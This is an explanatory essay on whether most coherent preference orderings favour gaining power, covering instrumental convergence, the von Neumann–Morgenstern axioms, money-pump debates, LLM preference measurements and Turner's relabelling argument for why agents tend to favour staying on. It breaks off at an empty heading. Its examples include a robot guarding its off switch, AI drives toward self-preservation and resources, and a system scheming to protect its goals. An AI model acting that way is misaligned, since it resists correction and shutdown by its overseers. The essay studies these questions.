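# Whether most von Neumann–Morgenstern coherent preference orderings have convergent instrumental incentives to gain power

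## The question and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps the agent achieve something else. For example, two people who want to buy entirely different things may both have reason to earn money. The claim matters in the study of artificial intelligence because, if it is true, observers could predict some of what a capable machine will do without knowing its final goals.

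In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about rational choice. It covers any agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms. Such an agent behaves as if it gave every possible outcome a number, called a utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest average utility. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are usually called "coherent". The question here is whether most of the coherent preferences an agent could have favour gaining power, which roughly means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

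### Instrumental convergence

The stock example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more games, which is very bad by its own standard, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. Nobody had to build in a desire to survive, because the goal of playing chess already gives the robot a reason to.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, presented this as a general pattern in which sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) added that the chess robot will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*,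 reduced the self-protection argument to one conditional about chess and the off switch, and reported that a nine-year-old nephew could follow it and explain it to friends.

The name and the usual formulation come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines an instrumental value as convergent when attaining it would raise the chance of achieving the agent's goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue it. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The case for self-preservation is similar to that for the chess robot. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future can often do something to promote it later if the agent is still around.

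Bostrom qualified his claims about most of the goals on the list. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Software that can copy itself freely need not care about any particular copy. An agent that arrives after its rivals have secured all the accessible resources may have nowhere to expand. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge like those people feel. For example, most adults in modern societies have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but people wouldn't call that reason a drive.

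Bostrom's wording leaves open how much convergence the thesis claims. His official statement refers to "a wide range of final goals", but the sentence introducing it says "almost any final goal". A thousand goals is a wide range, but it could still be a small fraction of the goals an agent might have. The difference matters for how people use the thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for expecting AI to disempower humanity rests on a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. With "most", one can at least try to make the claim precise by counting preference orderings.

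Power plays little explicit part in either founding paper. Later writers used it as a heading for the items on the lists. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains that an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals only while it exists, and that resources, information and cognitive enhancement give it more. Whether every item belongs under the heading is debatable, but most of the formal work has concentrated on the question about power.

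### The argument in four steps

As an argument about what to expect from future machines, the idea comes to this:

1. Advanced agents will have coherent preferences.
2. Most coherent preferences favour gaining power.
3. We can treat an agent's actual preferences like a draw from the possible ones.
4. So we should expect such agents to seek power.

Premise 2 is the question in the title. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, posed it in a 2021 post. The post also contains a proof, by relabelling outcomes, that counting coherent preference orderings gives the same answer as counting utility functions. The intuition in favour of the premise is that a machine has many futures open to it when it is on and very few when it is off, so whichever future it likes best is probably one of the many.

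Whether advanced machines will be coherent depends on the machines and the pressures that shape them. Omohundro thought they would be. He argued that incoherent agents can lose resources and get nothing in return (the "money-pump" argument), and that a self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them unless that took too many resources. Premise 2 is a mathematical claim once someone has defined the outcomes, "most" and "power", so people can prove or refute it without building anything.

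Premise 3 concerns how goals arise and how much anyone knows about them. It draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. If so, we can't infer what a machine wants from the fact that it is intelligent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that, without careful planning, we should think of a superintelligent agent's desires as a random sample from all possible desires. But Gallow calls it a fair worry that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. Tarsney interprets the randomness more modestly, as a way to express ignorance about what an agent wants, which doesn't require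 believing that engineers will actually choose goals at random.

The answer to premise 2 therefore doesn't settle whether the machines people build will seek power. Even if most coherent preferences favour power, designers might reliably produce machines from the minority. If most don't, the machines that companies build could still be among the exceptions, perhaps because people train them on tasks where control over the surroundings is useful. Also, having power may be useful to nearly anyone, but pursuing it has drawbacks. Nor does step 4 by itself imply catastrophic risk. As Tarsney sets out the longer argument, it also needs the premises that developers will find it hard to be very confident, before deployment, that they have trained a default tendency out of a new agent, and that an agent with superhuman capabilities and an instrumental interest in power would pose catastrophic risks.

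Premise 2 needs a well-defined collection of preferences to count, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies one.

### Outcomes and lotteries

An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences are ultimately about. It might be a state of the world, a whole history of the world, or a prize such as a holiday. The basic form of the theorem assumes finitely many outcomes.

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, which gives each outcome a probability so that the probabilities add up to 1. A coin toss for $10 or nothing is a lottery with probability ½ on each. A certain outcome is also a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome. Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes, and their probabilities are then multiplied. If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets to toss a second coin for $10, the two tosses together are the same lottery as a one-in-four chance of $10.

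That last step assumes that the decision maker cares only about the consequences and can work out their probabilities. *Decision Making under Risk* (2015), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course in microeconomic theory, makes this assumption explicit. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a two-stage draw does not satisfy it, unless the description of the outcome includes the suspense.

A preference ordering is a relation on lotteries that specifies, for any two lotteries A and B, whether the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent is indifferent between A and B if it finds each at least as good as the other, and strictly prefers A to B if it finds A at least as good as B but not the reverse.

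### The four axioms

**Completeness** requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson's (2015) entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of how someone might violate the axiom: they may be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. How demanding the axiom is depends on what a preference is. Many economists take preferences to record what an agent chooses or would choose, so completeness holds automatically, since the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may have no such judgement about two lotteries.

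**Transitivity** requires that if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C. Omohundro gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This traveller can spend a lifetime moving between the three cities without ending up better off.

**Continuity** requires that if the agent finds C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability *p* and A otherwise. A person breaks this axiom by refusing every gamble between death and a gain of $10, however small the chance of death. Many people say they would refuse, but as Steele and Stefánsson remark, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which is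 a gamble of this kind.

**Independence.** For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability *p* above zero, the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when it finds "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" at least as good as "B with probability *p*, otherwise C". Both gambles give the same chance of C, so C should not affect which one the agent prefers. *Decision Making under Risk* explains the axiom with a coin toss that first decides whether the agent gets its choice or gets C. An agent that prefers A to B should still prefer A when it hears about the toss.

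People break independence in an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, because they would rather have $2,400 for sure than take even a slight risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4, because they will probably get nothing anyway and the better prize is worth the extra risk. But the two gambles in each pair have the same last column, and without that column gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4. An agent that satisfies independence therefore cannot have both preferences.

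Completeness and independence are the most disputed of the four axioms as requirements of rationality, though continuity has critics too. The theorem shows what follows if an agent satisfies all four, not whether rationality requires them.

### The theorem

Let *u* be a function that gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by the lottery's probabilities:

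EU(L) = *p*₁*u*(O₁) + *p*₂*u*(O₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(Oₙ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome Oᵢ. The theorem is then as follows. Take a finite set of outcomes and a preference ordering on all the lotteries over them. The ordering satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that, for any two lotteries L and M, the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Moreover, two functions *u* and *v* represent the same ordering if and only if *v* = *au* + *b* for some positive number *a* and some number *b*.

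Because the theorem is an "if and only if", every coherent ordering has a utility function behind it, and every utility function, however odd, generates a coherent ordering. The space of coherent preferences is therefore the space of utility functions, if we treat functions that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant as the same. The later counting relies on this equivalence.

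The Allais choices show what it means for an ordering to have no utility function. Set the utility of $0 at 0 and that of $2,500 at 1, and let *x* be the utility of $2,400. Gamble 2 then has expected utility *x*, and gamble 1 has 0.33 + 0.66*x*, so preferring gamble 2 requires 0.34*x* > 0.33. Gamble 3 has expected utility 0.33, and gamble 4 has 0.34*x*, so preferring gamble 3 requires 0.33 > 0.34*x*. No value of *x* satisfies both inequalities.

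### How to build the utilities

The proof in *Decision Making under Risk* also shows how to construct a utility function. With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee a best and a worst outcome, possibly with ties. If the agent is indifferent between the best and the worst, it is indifferent among everything, and assigning every outcome utility 0 completes the construction. Otherwise, the best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets utility 0.

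The agent can compare any other outcome X with gambles between the best and worst outcomes. By independence, it prefers gambles with a higher chance of the best outcome. The gamble is at least as good as X when that chance is 1 and no better than X when it is 0. The utility of X is the chance at which the agent is indifferent between X and the gamble. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists, and it is unique because any higher chance would make the gamble strictly better than X.

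Probability-weighted averages of these numbers also match the agent's preferences among more complicated lotteries. If we replace each outcome of a lottery with the best-or-worst gamble that the agent finds equally good, independence implies that the agent is indifferent between the original lottery and the new one. The new lottery can end only in the best outcome or the worst. Its overall chance of the best outcome is the sum of each gamble's chance of the best outcome times the probability of reaching that gamble, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. The agent prefers higher chances of the best outcome, so it ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

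Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the method with a traveller who ranks holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam from best to worst. Cardiff gets a utility of 1 and Amsterdam gets 0. If the traveller is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok gets 0.75.

These three numbers are enough to rank every lottery over the three cities. Take two of them:

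- Lottery L gives Cardiff with probability 0.2, Bangkok with probability 0.6 and Amsterdam with probability 0.2. Its expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.
- Lottery M gives Cardiff with probability 0.7 and Amsterdam with probability 0.3. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70.

The traveller prefers M, even though M has the higher chance of the worst city, because M is better than L after the swap. For this traveller, the 0.6 chance of Bangkok in L is worth as much as a 0.45 chance of Cardiff and a 0.15 chance of Amsterdam. L is therefore equivalent to a lottery with a 0.65 chance of Cardiff, while M has a 0.70 chance.

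The endpoints 0 and 1 are a convention, like 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, the cities have utilities 5, 4 and 1. L now scores 3.6 and M scores 3.8, so their order is the same, as it would be for any pair of lotteries. Other kinds of transformation can change the order. Taking square roots keeps Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0 but raises Bangkok to about 0.87. The cities are still ranked the same way, but L now scores about 0.72 and M scores 0.70, so the preference between the lotteries has reversed. The square roots describe a different agent, one that likes Bangkok better relative to the other two cities. Utilities therefore represent both the ranking of outcomes and how far apart they are, as measured by the risks the agent would take to get from one to another.

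These utilities do not measure how strongly one agent feels compared with another. Two travellers may both assign 1, 0.75 and 0 to these cities, even though one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad of the three. The theorem gives no common scale, so anyone who wants to average over the utilities of many possible agents has to choose one as an additional assumption beyond the axioms.

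### What the theorem leaves open

By the theorem, a coherent agent ranks lotteries *as if* it were computing averages of *u*, but it may not store or compute anything of the sort. Omohundro also predicted that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals explicitly as utility functions. This may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Each lottery's chances are specified in advance, as in a casino, whereas a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has to judge how likely bad weather is. Steele and Stefánsson describe how Leonard Savage's 1954 theory handles such cases. It uses a larger set of axioms, from which one can derive both a utility function and a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. Omohundro appealed to an "expected utility theorem" of this broader kind in the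 talk, but the simpler theorem is enough for counting preferences.

Whoever applies the axioms must also decide what counts as an outcome, and that choice can make an apparent violation disappear. Someone who judges cars by speed in one comparison, safety in another and beauty in a third may seem to have intransitive preferences. Steele and Stefánsson report the philosopher John Broome's reply that if the comparison really changes how the person perceives a car, the description of the option should include that. Describing the options more finely removes the intransitivity, but it also means the axioms rule out less.

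The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences among lotteries fit together, but they place no limit on which outcomes it prefers. As Tarsney notes, maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of the final outcomes. The chess robot that guards its off switch is coherent, and so is a robot that gives utility 1 to being off and 0 to everything else, and will press the switch itself at the first opportunity. Gallow proves a general version of this point for one-off decisions. If two available acts differ in their expected consequences, then infinitely many possible desires make the first act more rational, and infinitely many others make the second more rational.

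Coherence alone therefore cannot show that an agent will seek power, and premise 2 would be indefensible with "all" in place of "most". Infinitely many preferences favour power, but infinitely many also favour the alternative, so the premise has to be a claim about proportions. That requires a way of measuring one infinite collection of preferences against another.

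## Whether advanced agents would have coherent preferences

The usual argument for premise 1, that advanced agents will have coherent preferences, is that incoherent agents lose things they value and get nothing in return. Omohundro made this argument, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). Their main tool is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time but that together leave it worse off by its own standard.

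### A money pump for transitivity

Yudkowsky's example is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose this person has a mushroom slice and a dollar, and will pay a penny to swap any slice for one they like better. A trader offers pineapple, then onion, then mushroom. The person accepts all three swaps and ends up with a mushroom slice again and 97 cents.

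| | Slice | Money |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | mushroom | $1.00 |
| After the first trade | pineapple | $0.99 |
| After the second trade | onion | $0.98 |
| After the third trade | mushroom | $0.97 |

Each trade gave the person something they preferred to what they had, yet they now have the slice they started with and three cents less. After 33 rounds they have a penny left.

This supports transitivity, which requires someone who prefers onions to pineapple and pineapple to mushrooms to find onions at least as good as mushrooms. This person doesn't. But the pump works only on cyclic preferences. An agent could also violate transitivity by preferring A to B and B to C while being indifferent between A and C, and a slightly different pump exploits those preferences. The agent pays a dollar to trade C for B and another to trade B for A, then accepts a dollar to trade A for C, and ends up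 with C again and a dollar less.

If the person in the pizza example knows that exactly three offers are coming, they can avoid the full cycle of trades by reasoning backwards. They would accept the last offer, so taking the onion slice means ending up with mushrooms and 97 cents. They would rather keep the pineapple slice and 99 cents, so they stop after one trade, having paid a penny for a slice they prefer to their original one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with arguments of this kind, including versions that also work against agents who plan ahead.

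### Why completeness is harder to defend

An agent with incomplete preferences has at least one preferential gap, a pair of options where it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A gap can look like indifference, because the agent may pick either option. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes the two by making one option slightly better. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills, they will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar, which shows that they have a gap. So pointing out that an agent has to choose something isn't enough to defend completeness.

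An agent with preference gaps can also be vulnerable to a money pump. For example, an agent that has the egg and a dollar may have no preference between that bundle and the album, or between the album and the egg alone. It may then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make either swap. It can follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it earlier turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. It keeps the album, which it doesn't consider worse than what it started with. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness.

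Following the rule could still be bad for the agent if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley proves that this never happens if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming, and can reason backwards. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It moves on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. Suppose the rule then forbids B, because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have taken A in the first place.

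A commenter found a case where the rule needs amending. If an agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better and the gamble goes badly, it may then be offered a slightly worse version of X. The rule makes it refuse, even though accepting would improve its position. Thornley agreed that the rule should apply only if the agent has learned nothing about how its gambles turned out since it turned down X.

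Gustafsson argues that agents should not rely on their past choices, because what it is rational to choose at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. If that is right, the egg that the agent gave up earlier is irrelevant. Thornley replies that this is a claim about rationality, while premise 1 is a prediction. To support the prediction, one would need to show that advanced machines won't take their earlier choices into account, but a machine with a good memory has an obvious motive to consider them.

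The dispute also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Writers on AI safety have often cited theorems as showing that any agent without a utility function will, in some situation, pick a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley also argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem link axioms to utility functions and aren't about losses. "Dutch book" arguments are about sure losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances, but it assumes complete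 and transitive preferences.

### The defenders' replies

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that a trader could complete the agent's preferences. Wherever the agent has no preference, the trader swaps its goods in whichever direction advances the money pump, and the agent has no reason to object. Once the preferences are complete, the complete class theorem applies. Thornley replied that an agent following the rule would object. Yudkowsky then compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for a concrete example of something powerful that steers the future, doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser, and still never passes up free gains. Thornley described only the abstract pattern, an arbitrarily powerful agent with a preferential gap between B and two versions of A. One possible agent is enough to refute a claim about all agents. But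 premise 1 is about what to expect, and the possibility of such an agent does less to show that anyone will build one or that training would tend to produce one.

Before Thornley's post, a review of Yudkowsky's essay argued that people who know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern result misunderstand the debate, because the important theorems derive the agent's probabilities instead of assuming them. This describes the complete class theorem fairly, but the theorem still assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

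Other commenters suspected that the rule makes an agent's preferences complete in practice. Once the agent has swapped the egg and dollar for the album, it acts as if it preferred the album to the egg. Thornley accepted that this would happen once an agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, though that might take a very long time or never happen. Until then, an observer who knows what kind of thing the agent cares about could detect a gap in its preferences. Suppose the agent chooses A over B, later swaps A for B, and then refuses to swap B for A plus a dollar. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would have taken the dollar.

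A related argument is that an agent with preference gaps would gain by committing in advance to certain trades, and that enough of these commitments would amount to complete preferences. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B, and trades only when it strictly prefers what is on offer. If it has A and could swap A for B, then B for an improved A, it refuses the first swap and misses the improvement. In the discussion of *Why not subagents*, Thornley's side answers that an agent with foresight will make the first swap because it can see that this leads to the improved A. The agent can keep its gaps in choices that don't involve a money pump.

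Thornley's logic seems right, at least for agents that can foresee their trades. It is less clear how well this assumption holds for real machines, and Thornley became less convinced of it during the discussion. An agent that cannot foresee its trades may lose money through some failures of transitivity that foresight would have made harmless. But making its preferences complete wouldn't guarantee that it avoids losses, since an agent with complete preferences can also turn down A because it mistakenly expects something better.

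### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

Even a sound money pump would support premise 1 only if advanced agents avoid being pumped. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) that we shouldn't expect them to avoid it completely. Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about completeness, and accepts that there are money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. This is odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each penny removes a risk.

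Bales then points to successful institutions that are exploitable. Suppose that on a three-member company board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they decide between each pair by majority vote, the board has the same circular preferences as the pizza eater. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because hardly anyone exploits such preferences or because voting has other advantages.

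The benefits of coherence are smaller than they seem. A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the trades. An agent that satisfies every axiom is still open to fraud, threats and traders with better information. Making a system coherent also takes effort that could go into making it better at something else, such as understanding the stock market. And if an agent represents the world in fine detail, the calculations needed to maximise expected utility exactly are intractable.

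Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push advanced systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. This claim is much weaker than premise 1, but it may be nearly enough for the argument about power. One of Thornley's critics noted that a very powerful AI could be coherent in every situation except one that never comes up. No utility function would represent its preferences exactly, but one would predict its behaviour very well, so the argument could survive violations like that. Incomplete preferences threaten the argument more, because an agent can have any number of gaps in its preferences, including in choices about power, and still avoid being money-pumped.

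### How an agent could become coherent

Coherence arguments do not make agents more coherent unless something acts on them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, identifies three ways this could happen. An incoherent agent might notice the problem and reform itself. Its designers, or a selection process that rewards success, might make it more coherent. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

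Grace illustrates self-reform with an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they could have had for $5. Some utility function would make this sequence ideal, but if the assistant actually values gyms, better gyms and money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change. Grace expects reform to leave an agent much as it was but less conflicted. For example, an agent that accepts any price between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve rather than start wanting something entirely different.

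It isn't obvious that an incoherent agent should want to become coherent. Grace raises this doubt in a footnote and leaves it open. The pizza eater dislikes losing three cents but liked each of the trades that added up to the loss. Nothing in its preferences determines whether it should stop preferring one topping to another or decide that it doesn't mind paying for the swaps.

Bales describes a similar difficulty for an agent that designs its own successor. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences cannot share all three of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, even though its designer prefers C.

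The objection applies to self-reform but not to the other two routes. A company that sells assistants doesn't want them to waste its customers' money, whatever the assistants prefer, and an agent that keeps losing resources will have less influence whether or not it minds. So the case for coherence is stronger where designers or competitors would punish the particular incoherence. Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. As Grace observes, they haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although engineers have built machines with abilities that took evolution far longer to produce.

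### Whether there are other stable kinds of mind

If these pressures do shape minds, they may not produce only expected-utility maximisers. In *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anna Salamon guesses that several simple mathematical patterns for a mind could each be stable for a time, and that people or language models that imitate one would get better at following it. On this view, a system that schemes to protect its goals may be imitating a familiar theory of rational agents, and might have imitated a different one.

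Salamon tentatively offers an economy as an example of an alternative. It becomes more effective over time, but it has no fixed utility function, because the people in it gain and lose influence. It also violates the independence axiom, because someone who cares a lot about a possible event spends money preparing for it, and so has less say over what the economy does if the event doesn't happen. Salamon admits having no theory of how an economy protects itself against invaders and thieves, but finds it equally unclear how a utility maximiser keeps stray goals from taking over parts of its own hardware.

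Oliver Habryka replied that coherence amounts to being impossible to exploit, rather than having a particular design of mind, and that most minds that want more of some things and less of others would want this. For example, someone offered a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back should decline at any price, unless they like taxis. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought this argument was close to circular. In his view, it shows that agents that care only about the state of the world in the distant future should be coherent about it, but an agent that also cares about keeping promises or being helpful can reasonably continue behaving in a way it knows is exploitable.

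Byrnes did see a competitive problem, because an AI that cares only about future paperclips will, other things equal, produce more of them than one that also cares about leaving humans in control. Salamon wasn't sure that such single-minded agents would fill the world with copies of themselves. An agent that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, since supervising them closely would take a lot of resources. Nobody in the exchange proved that another kind of mind is stable. But these arguments about what is possible weaken the inference from competition to coherence, because an agent can be effective without all its parts pursuing one goal.

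### Measuring language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the order reversed and combined the answers into a probability of choosing one outcome over the other. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities, treating each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

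P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. The probability is 50% when two outcomes have equal mean utilities, and it approaches 100% as the gap between the means grows relative to the noise.

More capable models were more coherent on every measure. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like the pizza eater's, whereas choosing at random within each pair would produce circles in 25% of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked about lotteries, they found that in larger models a lottery's utility was closer to the average utility of its prizes, even when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves. In open-ended questions, such as which painting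 to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

These results are good evidence that the models' stated preferences are mostly transitive, but much weaker evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how confidently and consistently a model chose, and a forced choice between "A" and "B" gives the model no way to report that it neither prefers one outcome nor is indifferent between them. To find such a gap, they would have had to take two outcomes that a model chose about equally often, improve one slightly, and see whether the model now favoured it. Combining answers from the two presentation orders also hides some inconsistency, because a model that always answers "A", whatever the outcomes are, is counted as indifferent.

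Stated preferences are even less closely linked to action, since even the largest models often failed to name the option with the highest fitted utility. Another result suggests that the models may be less coherent over time than at a single moment. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a different sum later, its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. An agent that kept applying such a curve would choose the larger, later sum when both were far off but switch to the smaller one when it was close, and a trader could profit from those reversals.

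The tested models are also well behind the agents of late 2026, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. If the trend has continued, present systems have more coherent stated preferences. But greater coherence did not come with a general preference for power. Mazeika and colleagues scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. The models' utilities had a moderate positive correlation with non-coercive power, and this correlation did not change with capability. For coercive power, the correlation became strongly negative in larger models, with some exceptions.

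### Premise 2 without completeness

Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, each coherent agent has one utility function, so counting utility functions leaves out agents with incomplete preferences. If such an agent satisfies suitable versions of the other axioms, a set of utility functions can represent its preferences. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher, and leaves the two unranked when the functions rank them differently.

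For example, suppose someone cares about love and money but has no exact rate of exchange between them. One of their utility functions weights money at 0.6 and love at 0.4, and the other reverses the weights. A career that offers 10 units of money and no love scores 6 on the first function and 4 on the second. A career that offers 10 units of love and no money scores 4 and 6. Neither career scores higher on both functions, so the person has a gap between them. Raising the first career's money to 11 units improves its scores to 6.6 and 4.4, but the gap remains.

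An agent with several utility functions strictly favours gaining power only if all of them do. Suppose that in some choice 70% of possible utility functions favour power and 30% favour the alternative, and that an agent has three functions drawn independently. All three favour power with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, and all three favour the alternative with probability 0.3³, or about 3%. The other 63% of such agents have a preferential gap, meaning they strictly favour neither option. So most of these agents can lack a strict preference for power even when most utility functions favour it, although the agents that do have a strict preference favour power by nearly 13 to 1. Real agents' functions would probably resemble one another, which would bring the figures closer to 70% and 30%.

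An agent with a gap in its preferences may still take power, depending on how it chooses between options its preferences don't rank. It might choose by habit, at random, or by keeping what it already has. Thornley has since proposed giving agents incomplete preferences on purpose, to stop them from resisting shutdown.

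## What "most preference orderings" means

Comparing totals cannot settle premise 2, that most coherent preferences favour gaining power, because infinitely many orderings favour it and infinitely many do not. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) avoids this problem by sorting an agent's possible goals into groups and counting within each group.

### Relabelling and orbits

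Relabelling keeps the list of utilities fixed and changes which outcome gets which utility. The traveller from earlier gave Cardiff 1, Bangkok 0.75 and Amsterdam 0. If we swap Cardiff and Amsterdam, we get a traveller who likes Amsterdam best and Cardiff least, and still gives Bangkok 0.75. The orbit of a preference ordering is the set of all orderings we can reach from it by relabelling. Every ordering belongs to exactly one orbit, and when there are finitely many outcomes, each orbit is finite.

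Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down (outcome S) or stay on and then choose between outcomes A and B. If S has utility 3, A has 2 and B has 1, the agent prefers to be shut down. Its orbit has six members:

| S | A | B | Best outcome | What the agent favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | S | shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | S | shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A | staying on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A | staying on |
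| 2 | 1 | 3 | B | staying on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B | staying on |

Four of the six favour staying on. Orbits are smaller when some outcomes have equal utilities. With utilities 1, 0 and 0, the orbit has three members, one for each place the 1 can go, and two of them favour staying on. With 1, 1 and 0, the orbit also has three members. One gives both 1s to A and B, so it favours staying on. In the other two, S ties for best with either A or B, so the agent is indifferent between shutdown and staying on.

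*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses Pac-Man to explain why this happens in every orbit. The player can die to a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If death is strictly best under a utility function, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry strictly best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple strictly best. Each function that favours death therefore has two partners that favour survival. No two functions share a partner, because undoing the swap leads back to only one of them. So in every orbit, at least twice as many functions favour survival as favour death.

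### The definition of "most"

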